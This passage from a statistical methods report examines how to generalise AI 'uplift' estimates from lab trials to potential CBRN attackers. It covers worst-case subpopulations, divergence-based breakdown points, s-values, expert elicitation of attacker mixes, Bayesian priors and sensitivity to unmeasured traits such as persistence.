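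Colnet and colleagues give a medical example of such a constant ratio. Drugs that lower blood pressure multiplied the risk of a stroke within five years by 0.6, both in patients who started with a 20% risk and in those who started with 1.5%. The drugs therefore reduced the risk by 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 points in the second. A doctor could apply the ratio to any mix of these patients, but would still need their initial risk to say how many strokes the drugs would prevent.

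In general, though, Colnet and colleagues find that the difference is easier to generalize from one population to another. Researchers need to adjust only for traits that change the difference, whereas for the ratio they usually also need to adjust for traits that affect success without treatment. Colnet and colleagues add that when an outcome either happens or does not, the difference can be constant only for some starting chances of success, since nobody with a 95% chance can gain 10 percentage points.

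Uplift can also be measured by the ratio of failures instead of successes. AI reduces a PhD's chance of failure by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, but reduces it by only about 1% for the "others" group, from 99.9% to 99%. PhDs therefore benefit most from AI by this measure, although they benefit least when uplift is measured by the ratio of successes.

The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects how alarming a result sounds. Colnet and colleagues cite studies in which doctors' willingness to prescribe a treatment depended on the scale used to describe its effect, and note that newspapers mostly report relative effects. "AI makes attackers six times as likely to succeed" and "AI raises attackers' chance of success by three percentage points" could describe the same estimate. The difference is the right measure for predicting the number of additional successes, so a report that uses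 only a ratio should also include the success rate without AI.

### Traits that vary continuously

Education divides people into a few groups, but years of laboratory experience or hours of practice with AI can take any value, so an analyst can't list the share of attackers at each one. Instead, the analyst starts from a reference distribution, such as that of the trial's volunteers or a best guess about attackers, and limits how far the attackers' distribution may depart from it.

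One way to set the limit is with the *density ratio*, a type's share of attackers divided by its share of the reference population. Ordinary reweighting uses these ratios as its weights.

If each type is between half and twice as common among attackers as in the reference, uplift is highest when the third of people who gain most have their weight doubled and everyone else has theirs halved. The fraction is a third because the weights must total 1 (2 × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = 1). With the would-be attackers as the reference, the highest uplift is 5.7 points. The lowest is 2.1 points, which comes from doubling the weight of the third who gain least and halving everyone else's. The same method works for any number of types because it only requires ranking people by how much they gain.

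Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, limit only how much more common a type can become. They consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a given fraction of the people studied, and calculate the worst average effect in any of them. This equals the average effect among the fraction of people with the worst results. Investors use the same calculation to estimate average losses in the worst few per cent of cases.

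For a medicine, the worst result is a small benefit or a harm. For misuse it is a large gain, so the relevant average is over the attackers whom AI helps most:

| Smallest subpopulation allowed, as a share of would-be attackers | Highest possible average uplift in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 10.9 |
| 10% | 11.7 |
| 1% | 20 |

The tenth of would-be attackers with the most uplift consists of all the PhDs, who are 1.7% of the total, and enough people with bachelor's degrees to make up the other 8.3%. Their average gain is (1.7 × 20 + 8.3 × 10) ÷ 10 = 11.7 points. If the attackers in some future year were any tenth of the people Righetti's rates describe, their average uplift would be at most 11.7 points, assuming they have the same average gains as other people with their education.

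The analyst still has to choose the size. Jeong and Namkoong suggest basing it on knowledge of the subject and using a smaller fraction when the people studied are less representative. The analyst can also use the size of the smallest known group that the conclusion ought to cover. If there is no good reason to prefer one size, they recommend showing results for a range of sizes and finding the size at which the conclusion changes.

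Their analysis of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, shows that a modest change in the population can undo a finding. In 2009 survey data covering almost 83,000 people in the western United States, enrolment in Medicaid was associated with more visits to the doctor, and the average effect was distinguishable from zero. But the worst-case effect was indistinguishable from zero even among subpopulations as large as 80% of the sample. In later years, as the population changed, the average effect also became indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, an experiment on attitudes to public spending, with about 21,000 respondents, found that calling a programme "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" increased opposition to it, and the worst-case effect remained distinguishable from zero among subpopulations as small as 20% of the sample.

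Jeong and Namkoong warn that their method gives a meaningful guarantee only when the study includes varied participants, however large the sample. We could learn nothing about experts from a trial that included only beginners, even by looking at the 1% of participants with the most uplift.

Another way to set the limit is with a single number for the overall distance between two distributions. The usual choice here is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

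D = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

where p(x) is the reference share of type x, q(x) is its share among attackers and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio among the attackers. It is zero if the two mixes are identical and grows as they separate, and its unit is the *nat*. A *divergence ball* contains every mix within a chosen distance of the reference. It allows a rare type to become many times more common, as long as it remains a small part of the whole.

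Within a radius of 0.1 nats around the mix of would-be attackers, average uplift ranges from 1.6 to 5.5 points. The mix in case histories that include only successes is about 2.4 nats away. Few people have an intuition for whether 0.1 nats is a large distance, so a choice of radius is hard to defend as an assumption.

### The smallest change that overturns a conclusion

An analyst can avoid choosing a radius by starting from the conclusion. Suppose a report concludes that average uplift is below 5 points, because its estimate for the would-be attackers is 3.3. The conclusion's *breakdown point* is the smallest change in the mix that would raise the average to 5. Readers can then judge whether a change that large is likely.

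If all attackers were either bachelors, who gain 10 points, or others, who gain 0.9, the average gain would reach 5 points when bachelors made up (5 − 0.9) ÷ (10 − 0.9) = 45% of them. With three groups, many mixes average 5 points, so the analyst needs a measure of distance to decide which is nearest.

Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Spini wants researchers to report the distance to the nearest mix that overturns a finding as a "third number", next to the estimate and its standard error. The nearest mix has a simple form:

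q*(x) = p(x) exp(λ τ(x)) / Σ p(x) exp(λ τ(x))

This is *exponential tilting*. It multiplies each group's share by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's gain, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. The number λ sets the strength of the tilt, and the analyst increases it until the average uplift reaches the threshold. (To find the nearest mix with a lower average, λ is negative.) Reaching 5 points takes a λ of about 0.07:

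| | PhDs | Bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original share | 1.7% | 22.7% | 75.6% |
| Factor | 4.02 | 2.01 | 1.06 |
| New share, after rescaling | 5.2% | 34.2% | 60.6% |

A mix of about 5% PhDs, 34% bachelor's degree holders and 61% others is therefore enough to overturn the conclusion. This mix diverges from the original by about 0.064 nats.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, convert the same distance to a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is exp(−D), where D is the divergence of the nearest distribution that changes the conclusion. A value close to 1 means a tiny change would overturn the conclusion, and 0 means no permitted change would. They recommend treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. For the claim that uplift is below 5 points, the s-value is exp(−0.064), or 0.94, so the claim is highly unstable by this standard. The claim that uplift is below 10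 points is more stable. The nearest mix that overturns it has 25% PhDs, 48% bachelors and 27% others, at a distance of 0.75 nats, which gives an s-value of 0.47.

The claim that AI helps attackers on average has an s-value of 0 because all three groups gain something, so no mix of them can have an average gain of zero or less. Changing the mix can reverse the sign of the average effect only if AI helps some groups and harms others.

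Gupta and Rothenhäusler base the cut-off of 0.6 on their own experience, and say that a threshold should generally depend on how much populations are expected to differ. Spini shows how to make that comparison using a 2008 experiment in which Oregon allocated Medicaid places by lottery. Winning the lottery reduced the share of people with out-of-pocket medical costs by 5.8 percentage points. The nearest mix of recipients for which this benefit disappears is 0.327 nats from the mix in the experiment. Spini then used census data to measure how far each state's eligible population was from the people in the experiment, based on age, sex, race, education and whether they lived in a city.

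Twenty-four states were closer than 0.327 nats, so the benefit should also appear there if those five traits capture all the relevant differences. The census did not record health, which also affected how much people benefited. If differences in health add 20% to the distance, the number of states falls to nineteen, and if they double it, only Oregon, Colorado and Washington remain. Even Oregon's eligible population was 0.127 nats from the people in the experiment, twice the distance that overturns the 5-point claim about attackers. This comparison is rough because distances tend to be larger when they cover more traits.

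Under Spini's other interpretation, the divergence determines how many attackers an analyst would have to observe to notice that the mix had changed. This doesn't require a census of attackers, which nobody has. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the new mix from the original, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst would need to know the education of roughly 70 attackers drawn at random. The CBRN database has only 13 relevant individuals, which is far too few, so the existing records could not reveal a change large enough to overturn the conclusion.

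### Whether the nearest change is a plausible one

A change in the mix of attackers can be small in statistical distance and still be unrealistic. Exponential tilting sets the new mix only by how much each type gains from AI, and there may be no social process that would produce it. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes this objection with an example about laboratory tests in hospitals. In the example, looking for the 20% of patients on whom a model performs worst amounts to imagining a hospital that always tests healthy people and never tests sick ones. A model that fails in such a hospital may still be safe to use in a real one.

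The problem gets worse as the number of traits grows. With three groups, the nearest mix can only make educated attackers more common, but with hundreds of combinations of skill, money, patience and organisation, it could make more common a set of types that share nothing except a large gain. The distance would then understate how robust the conclusion is.

The distance also depends partly on the choice of measure. The nearest mix by divergence moves about 15% of attackers into a different group. The mix that moves the fewest attackers replaces 9% of them, all from the "others" group, with PhDs. That makes PhDs six times as common, which is a larger change when measured by divergence. Spini prefers the divergence partly because it does not depend on the units of a trait, so measuring experience in months or on a logarithmic scale gives the same result. This is a good technical reason, but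 it does not show which change is more likely among attackers.

The usual reply is to consider only changes that someone can describe. Gupta and Rothenhäusler define *directional* s-values, which allow only the distribution of named traits to change and hold everything else fixed given those traits. In one of their examples, a statistical relationship has an s-value of 0.465 when any change is possible, but 0 when only the distribution of the explanatory variable can change. The calculations for attackers are already directional, because only education varies. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* goes further and has the analyst write an explicit formula for the change, with a parameter for its size.

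The mix of attackers can differ from the analyst's estimate only if some people are more or less inclined to attack than the analyst thought, so the natural parameters to vary are the intent rates. If only one rate changes, the average uplift reaches 5 points when the rate for PhDs is 7.7 times Righetti's central estimate, when the rate for bachelors is 2.5 times the central estimate, or when the rate for others is less than half of it. All three changes are within Righetti's ranges. The nearest mix by divergence is also plausible. It requires the ratio of the PhDs' intent rate to that of the "others" group to be 3.8 times the central estimate, and the same ratio for bachelors to be 1.9 times the central estimate.

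Despite the objection, ordinary uncertainty about intent is enough to overturn the claim that uplift is below 5 points. The claim that uplift is below 10 points holds, but only narrowly, since the most unfavourable combination of rates within Righetti's ranges gives 9.9. It would fail if the gain for bachelors were 11 points instead of the 10 assumed in the example.

### Adding sampling error

All of these bounds treat the three gains as known. A trial would only estimate them, and the errors would be considerable. Suppose researchers recruited 100 volunteers from each group, 300 in all, and gave AI to half of them. This would be a large study by current standards, since the median study that Paskov and colleagues examined had 110 participants. The approximate 95% ranges, in points, would be:

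| Volunteers in each group | Mix known to be the would-be attackers | PhDs 0–10%, bachelors 10–50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 to 6.3 | −0.9 to 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 0.9 to 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 to 3.6 | 1.5 to 7.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.8 to 7.4 |

With 100 volunteers in each group, the range extends above 5 points even if the mix of attackers is known exactly, so the claim that uplift is below 5 points is already in doubt. With 1,000 in each group, sampling error alone no longer casts doubt on the claim, and the mix becomes the main source of uncertainty.

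The figures in the first row are rough because people without relevant training so rarely succeed. If their chance of success is 0.1% without AI and 1% with it, there is a 58% chance that none of the 100 volunteers in that group would succeed. The researchers would then estimate a gain of zero for the group that makes up three quarters of would-be attackers. A better estimate would require a much larger trial or an easier task, and with an easier task it would be unclear how the results relate to the full one.

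Averages over small subpopulations are even harder to estimate. With 100 volunteers in each group, the standard error is 1.5 points for all would-be attackers and 4.1 points for the most-uplifted tenth. Estimating the second average as precisely as the first would take about seven times as many volunteers. If there are many types of people, researchers may also choose the types that happened to do well in the trial and mistake their luck for a large effect. Jeong and Namkoong reduce this risk by using one part of the data to identify the people who fare worst and another part to measure the effect on them.

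Breakdown points have sampling error too. Spini advises using the lower end of the confidence interval, because overestimating the breakdown point makes a finding appear more robust than it is. In the Oregon experiment, the estimated breakdown point is 0.327 nats with a standard error of 0.102, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 0.16 nats. Only three states are closer than that limit, compared with twenty-four that are closer than 0.327 nats.

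## How should uncertain expert judgements about attackers be used?

Nobody can sample attackers, so analysts usually have to ask people what mix of attackers they expect. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as partly a way to make up for evaluations that do not measure what risk models need.

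### Asking for shares

Elicitations normally ask for quantiles as well as a best guess. An expert who gives 5% and 46% as the 5th and 95th percentiles for the share of attackers with a bachelor's degree thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the share is below 5% and the same chance that it is above 46%.

Shares are awkward to elicit because they must add up to 100%, and even a consistent expert's medians for the separate groups may not. This is because a share that is probably tiny but might be large has a median well below its mean. One solution is to ask first what share of attackers have PhDs, then what share of the rest have bachelor's degrees. Any two answers between 0% and 100% give three shares that add up to 100%. Another solution, which Righetti used, is to ask for the size and intent rate of each group and calculate the shares from those.

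Errors in estimated intent rates affect the attacker mix very differently depending on whether they are correlated. Suppose an expert's intent rates for bachelors and for the "others" group each have a 90% range that extends a factor of ten in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the ratio between the rates could be wrong by a factor of about 26 in either direction, and the average uplift among attackers without PhDs could be anywhere from 1 to 9 percentage points. If the expert has overestimated both rates by the same factor, the mix does not change. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. For the attacker mix, it would be better to ask experts directly how much more inclined one group is to attack than another.

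Experts' judgements can be combined in several ways. In a Delphi study, which builders of AI cyber risk models have used, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet with a facilitator and write down their judgements privately. They then discuss them and agree on the probability distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Both methods can expose misunderstandings, but they can also produce agreement through social pressure.

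The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by accuracy. Experts answer extra questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Those whose 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time get more weight, especially if their ranges are narrow. Suitable questions are hard to find here because nobody knows the answer to any question about the mix of attackers.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is the closest available test, though it concerns laboratory work. It asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial that Hong and colleagues ran with mid-2025 models. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on general questions, came closest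 with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The same people had also estimated the risk that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18% and the same gap was about 70-fold, so selecting the most accurate forecasters left most of the disagreement in place. Selecting them may help even less with estimates of the attacker mix, because predicting how novices perform in a laboratory is a different skill from judging who would want to start an epidemic.

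After respondents learned the trial results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk under hypothetical future trial results varied much less. It is unclear how much of this change came from the trial results and how much from seeing the other forecasts.

Estimates also depend on who is on the panel. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than specialists did. Some researchers now use language models as simulated experts because they are cheap and always available. Jackson and colleagues warn that the models' estimates reflect their training data, and that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular. Ten simulated experts from one model would also tend to make the same errors, so close agreement among them would be weak evidence that their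 estimates are right.

### How much experts disagree

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but the researchers tested a model and found that it already did. Experts underestimated AI on this written test, while the forecasters in the later study overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. These errors suggest that estimates of AI's gains should come from trials wherever possible, and that experts should be asked only about the mix of attackers.

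We cannot tell from these answers what mix of attackers the experts had in mind. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, about four times the baseline, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. One expert might give this answer because they think few non-experts would try, and another because they think many would try but the police would stop them.

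The review of Righetti's model is more useful because the reviewers estimated each input separately. Six specialists and five superforecasters each spent about five hours giving 5th and 95th percentiles for every input, and they could revise these after seeing the group's answers and reasons. They also gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's result. The table shows the yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic, with 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. Each figure for the reviewers is the median of their individual answers.

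| | Righetti | Six specialists | All eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| With AI, in Righetti's scenario | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The medians are similar, although the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first. Individual answers varied far more, and for some inputs one reviewer's entire range lay outside another's. Taking the median of each percentile hides this disagreement. If one expert gives a range of 1–3% and another gives 30–40%, the combined range is 15.5–21.5%, which both experts consider unlikely.

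The reviewers also disagreed about who would attack. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and two argued the opposite. The median superforecaster's range for the intent rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees was about three times as high as Righetti's. Tripling every group's rate would leave the average uplift at 3.3 points, while tripling only the rate for the bachelor's group would raise it to 5.4. A table of medians for each input does not show which answers came from the same person, so readers cannot use it to tell these cases apart.

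### Averaging the experts

Two of the reviewers' comments can be turned into rough mixes by taking each to its limit. One reviewer rejected the idea that people without a STEM degree are 30 times less inclined to attack than PhDs, which in its extreme form means that every group has the same intent rate. Another thought it extremely unlikely that a person without a STEM background would make a serious attempt, which in its extreme form means that the "others" group never tries. Together with Righetti's own rates, this gives three positions:

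| Position | PhDs | Bachelors | Others | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's intent rates | 2% | 23% | 76% | 3.3 |
| All groups equally inclined | 0.07% | 9% | 91% | 1.7 |
| Others never try | 7% | 93% | 0% | 10.7 |
| Average of the three mixes | 3% | 42% | 55% | 5.2 |

The simplest way to use these answers is to average them into one mix, which gives 5.2 points. That figure matches none of the three positions, and it is above 5 even though two of them are well below 5. Taking the median position instead gives 3.3 points. Reporting either number alone would hide the main disagreement, which is whether people without technical training would try at all.

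Averaging the intent rates instead of the shares gives another answer. If everyone's rate under the second position is 0.01 per million a year, the averaged rates imply an uplift of 3.5 points. If that rate is 0.1 per million, the uplift falls to 2.1 points, because the second position then implies far more attackers than the others and dominates the average. This weighting is right for predicting how many successes AI would add. To estimate how much AI helps a typical attacker when each position is equally likely to be correct, the analyst should average the shares.

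### A probability distribution over the mix

An analyst can also treat the mix itself as uncertain and give it a probability distribution. The standard choice for shares that add up to 100% is the *Dirichlet distribution*, whose density is proportional to

q₁^(a₁−1) × q₂^(a₂−1) × q₃^(a₃−1)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of the three groups. The positive numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. Their proportions set the expected mix, and their total, A, sets how confident the analyst is in it. To centre the distribution on the would-be attackers with A = 10, the analyst uses weights of 0.17 for PhDs, 2.27 for bachelors and 7.56 for others. If the analyst later learned the education of one randomly chosen attacker, the weight of that person's group would rise by 1. A total weight of 10 therefore represents about as much confidence as ten observed attackers would give.

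If researchers know the gains exactly, the standard deviation of transported uplift is

√(Σ p(x) (τ(x) − 3.3)² / (A + 1)) = 4.39 / √(A + 1)

where p(x) is the expected share of each group and 3.3 is the average uplift for the expected mix.

| Total weight A | 90% range for the bachelors' share | Standard deviation of uplift | Chance that uplift exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1–74% | 2.5 points | 22% |
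| 10 | 5–46% | 1.3 points | 11% |
| 50 | 14–33% | 0.6 points | 1% |

The expected uplift is 3.3 points in every row. An analyst with a total weight of 50 would be almost certain that uplift is below 5 points, while one with a total weight of 2 would put the chance of 5 points or more at over one in five. The thirteen relevant cases in the CBRN database give little support for a weight as high as 50.

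The Dirichlet distribution is convenient, but its single total weight controls the uncertainty about every share. It therefore can't represent the views of an expert who is fairly sure what share of attackers have bachelor's degrees but has no idea what share have PhDs. If an expert's ranges for different groups imply very different total weights, the analyst should use a more flexible distribution, for example one built from uncertain intent rates.

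### Why trial results do not correct the distribution

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a probability distribution that describes beliefs before seeing the data, and a *posterior* describes beliefs afterwards. With enough data, people who start with different priors usually end up with similar posteriors. This does not happen for the attacker mix. If τ stands for the gains of all the groups and q for the mix, then

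p(τ, q | data) ∝ p(data | τ) × p(τ) × p(q | τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The trial results appear only in p(data | τ), which depends on how much each group gains and not on how many attackers belong to it. They change beliefs about the gains, but the last term, the belief about the mix for given gains, is the same before and after the trial. An expert might believe that large gains for bachelors would tempt more bachelors to attack, in which case a trial that found such gains would change the expected mix. It would do so only through the link that the expert had assumed, and the trial would provide no evidence for that link.

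Increasing the size of the trial therefore soon stops helping. With equal numbers of volunteers from each group, the approximate standard deviation of transported uplift is:

| Volunteers in each group | Total weight 2 | Total weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |

With unlimited volunteers and a total weight of 10, the 90% interval for uplift is about 1.5 to 5.8 points. It is narrower than the bounds of 0.9 and 20 only because of the prior. Likewise, the 89% probability that uplift is below 5 points is the prior probability of the mixes that average less than 5. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) makes the general point that priors on untestable assumptions usually matter however large the sample is, and that knowing where a claim breaks down shows how much they matter for that claim.

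### Keeping a set of distributions

Analysts can avoid this false precision by using a set of priors instead of a single one. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) divides the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that they cannot. Here, data can revise beliefs about attackers' gains but not beliefs about the mix of attackers. The analyst therefore chooses one prior for the gains, combines it with every possible belief about the mix, and reports the lowest and highest posterior probability of each claim.

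Suppose a trial with 1,000 volunteers in each group found the gains that Righetti assumed. Any reader who accepts the trial and exchangeability should then be at least roughly 97% sure that AI helps attackers on average, whatever mix of attackers they expect. This is because even the group that gains least probably gains something. The posterior probability that uplift is below 5 points would range from 0% to almost 100% depending on the mix, so the trial would not settle that claim. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting such figures next to an ordinary Bayesian result, so that readers can separate the influence of the data from that of the prior.

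The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of sets of probabilities. In it, a person's lower probability for an event is the highest price they would pay for a bet that returns £1 if the event happens, and their upper probability is the lowest price they would sell that bet for. Someone who knows little can leave a wide gap between the two prices, whereas a single probability would force them to buy and sell at the same price.

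Walley also proposed a version of the Dirichlet model that fixes the total weight, A, and allows every possible expected mix. If k of n randomly chosen attackers are graduates, the expected share of graduates lies between k/(n + A) and (k + A)/(n + A). The range is 0% to 100% without any cases, and 38% to 63% with a total weight of 2 and three graduates among six attackers. These are limits on the expected share, so the true share could still lie outside them. The range narrows only with evidence about attackers, and real case records would first need correcting for missing attackers.

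A set can also consist of the experts' own mixes. In the example, keeping all three gives an uplift of 1.7 to 10.7 points. Adding every weighted average of the three mixes does not widen this range, because each average mix has an uplift equal to the same weighted average of the three uplifts. But the range depends entirely on who was on the panel, and a single expert with unusual views can set one end of it.

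### The case for a single distribution

Bounds can discard knowledge about who the attackers are. The upper bound of 20 points requires every attacker to have a PhD, and none of the three positions is close to that. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) makes this objection to allowing every possible prior, because researchers often have partly credible evidence that they don't want to discard, and because a prior concentrated on an extreme value may be less sensible than one that spreads its probability. A range of 0.9 to 20 points doesn't distinguish a mix of attackers that nobody believes from one that several experts would defend.

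A single distribution also needs less justification when only the expected uplift matters. In the Dirichlet example, the expected uplift is 3.3 points whatever the total weight, so an analyst would have to justify only the centre of the distribution. The total weight matters when a decision depends on the chance of a large uplift.

Giacomini and colleagues propose a compromise in which the analyst starts with a benchmark prior and considers every prior within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. This is like the divergence ball around a mix, except that the ball contains beliefs about which mix is correct. If the benchmark gives the three positions equal probability, a radius of 0.1 nats gives an expected uplift of 3.6 to 7.0 points. They recommend choosing the radius by asking for a range that people can judge. Here, a radius of 0.1 nats lets the probability of the third position,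 in which the "others" group never tries, vary from about 14% to 55%, and an expert can judge whether that range is reasonable without knowing what a nat is.

| Use of the three positions | Uplift in points |
|---|---|
| Median position | 3.3 |
| Average of the mixes | 5.2 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 nats of equal | 3.6 to 7.0 |
| Every position kept | 1.7 to 10.7 |

The compromise seems the best summary when experts have given reasons for their views. But it depends on the benchmark, so it should appear with the full range and each expert's position.

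### Letting readers use their own mix

Readers who disagree with a report's assumed mix of attackers can recalculate the average uplift only if the trial publishes the uplift for each group. If it also publishes each group's success rates with and without AI, and the number of volunteers, readers can calculate ratios and sampling error.

Each expert's answers should be listed separately, without names if necessary, and group sizes should be kept separate from intent rates. Readers can then see which answers came from the same expert and replace one doubtful rate while keeping the rest. Jackson and colleagues argue that when models based on different assumptions give different results, the differences show which assumptions matter most. In the example, they would point to the intent rate of people without technical training as the input most worth investigating.

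The report should also say which prior it used, how the analyst chose its total weight, and what the bounds would be without the prior. Righetti's model is available as an online calculator where readers can enter their own assumptions. A similar tool for transported uplift would need only a share and a gain for each group, and it could show when a reader's mix of groups overturns the report's conclusion.

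## What if attackers differ from volunteers in something the trial did not measure?

Suppose a trait that the trial did not record, such as patience, changes how much AI helps. If that trait is more common among attackers than among volunteers with the same education, the uplift estimate will be wrong even if the attacker mix is estimated perfectly.

### Traits that a trial may miss

A trial's design can hold a trait the same for every volunteer or leave it unrecorded. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, every volunteer had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory that they could use openly. Attackers might work in a team or have to hide what they are doing. They might give up after two weeks or carry on for a year, and they might have used AI every day for years or hardly at all. Because all the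 volunteers worked alone, the trial provides no evidence about teams.

Persistence varied among the volunteers. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, a gain of 13.6 percentage points before rounding. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gain was 17.2 points. By subtraction, two of the 13 less regular attenders in the AI arm succeeded, as did two of the 12 in the control arm, so their success rates were almost the same. This is consistent with AI helping persistent people more. But 25 people are very few, and access to AI may have affected who kept coming, so random assignment no longer ensures that the people being compared are alike.

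Researchers already treat skill with AI as a trait that matters. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compares people who test computer systems for security weaknesses with and without a language model. The researchers paired their 40 participants mainly by testing experience and secondarily by experience with AI tools, then randomly assigned one member of each pair to use AI. Pairing makes the two groups more alike without making the participants more like attackers.

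Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier AI use, biology experience or nonverbal reasoning changed the effect of AI on the cell task. Nonverbal reasoning predicted success almost equally well in both arms, so it seems to affect success without affecting uplift. With 153 volunteers, though, the tests could have missed important traits. If people one standard deviation above average in some trait (higher than about 84% of volunteers) gained 10 points more from AI than average people do, a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

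### Strength times imbalance

Asiaee and colleagues show that the error from an unmeasured trait is the product of two quantities: how strongly the trait changes the effect, and how far its average differs between attackers and volunteers. Let u be a person's level of the trait, for example persistence. As an approximation, suppose that among people with measured traits x, the gain from AI rises or falls in a straight line with u:

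gain = t(x) + β(x) u

Here t(x) is the gain of a person with u = 0, and β(x) is the *strength*, the extra gain for each additional unit of persistence. If volunteers with traits x have an average persistence of v(x), their average gain is t(x) + β(x) v(x). If attackers with the same measured traits have an average of a(x), theirs is t(x) + β(x) a(x). Subtracting one from the other removes t(x) and leaves β(x) × [a(x) − v(x)]. The difference in brackets is the *imbalance*, Δ(x). Averaging over the attacker distribution gives

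τ_Q = τ_X + Σ q(x) β(x) Δ(x)

where τ_X is the reweighted estimate that ignores persistence. The sum on the right is the δ of the simplest sensitivity analysis, now split into two parts that an analyst can consider separately. If either part is zero for every group, there is no error.

In the earlier two-group example, persistence had a strength of 20 points among trained people. Its imbalance was 0.3, because 80% of trained attackers were persistent, compared with 50% of trained volunteers. Multiplying the two shows that the estimate for trained attackers was 6 points too low. Trained attackers were half of all attackers, so the overall estimate was 3 points too low.

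The imbalance is the difference in the unmeasured trait between attackers and volunteers with the same measured traits. Attackers might be 1.5 standard deviations more persistent than volunteers overall, partly because they are better educated and educated people are more persistent. Reweighting by education then removes part of the difference, and only the rest counts as imbalance. In *Causal effect on a target population*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2021) give a formula for the part that reweighting removes, but warn that the formula fails if the measured and unmeasured traits are related differently in the two populations.

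An analyst who cannot estimate the two quantities can set limits on them. If the strength is at most Γ in either direction and the imbalance is at most Λ, the true uplift lies in the interval

τ_X ± ΓΛ

Take the 13.6-point gain as the reweighted estimate, and suppose that Γ is 10 points per standard deviation and Λ is 1.5 standard deviations. The product is 15 points, so the interval runs from −1.4 to 28.6 points. An imbalance of 1.5 is large. If persistence follows a bell curve, it means that the average attacker is more persistent than 93% of volunteers. Other limits give:

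| Strength, in points per standard deviation | Λ = 0.5 | Λ = 1 | Λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 5 | 11.1 to 16.1 | 8.6 to 18.6 | 6.1 to 21.1 |
| Γ = 10 | 8.6 to 18.6 | 3.6 to 23.6 | −1.4 to 28.6 |
| Γ = 20 | 3.6 to 23.6 | −6.4 to 33.6 | −16.4 to 43.6 |

Knowing the direction of both quantities halves the interval. If persistent people gain more from AI and attackers are more persistent than volunteers, the range with Γ = 10 and Λ = 1.5 is 13.6 to 28.6. If AI mainly helps people who would otherwise give up, as in Righetti's example of fitting three months of attempts into one, the range for more persistent attackers is −1.4 to 13.6. Colnet and colleagues recommend tracking the sign for this reason.

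None of these ranges includes sampling error. Asiaee and colleagues suggest extending the ordinary confidence interval by the product ΓΛ at each end, which is cautious but simple. For the cell task, the 95% confidence interval is about −2 to 29 points, and extending it by 15 points at each end gives about −17 to 44.

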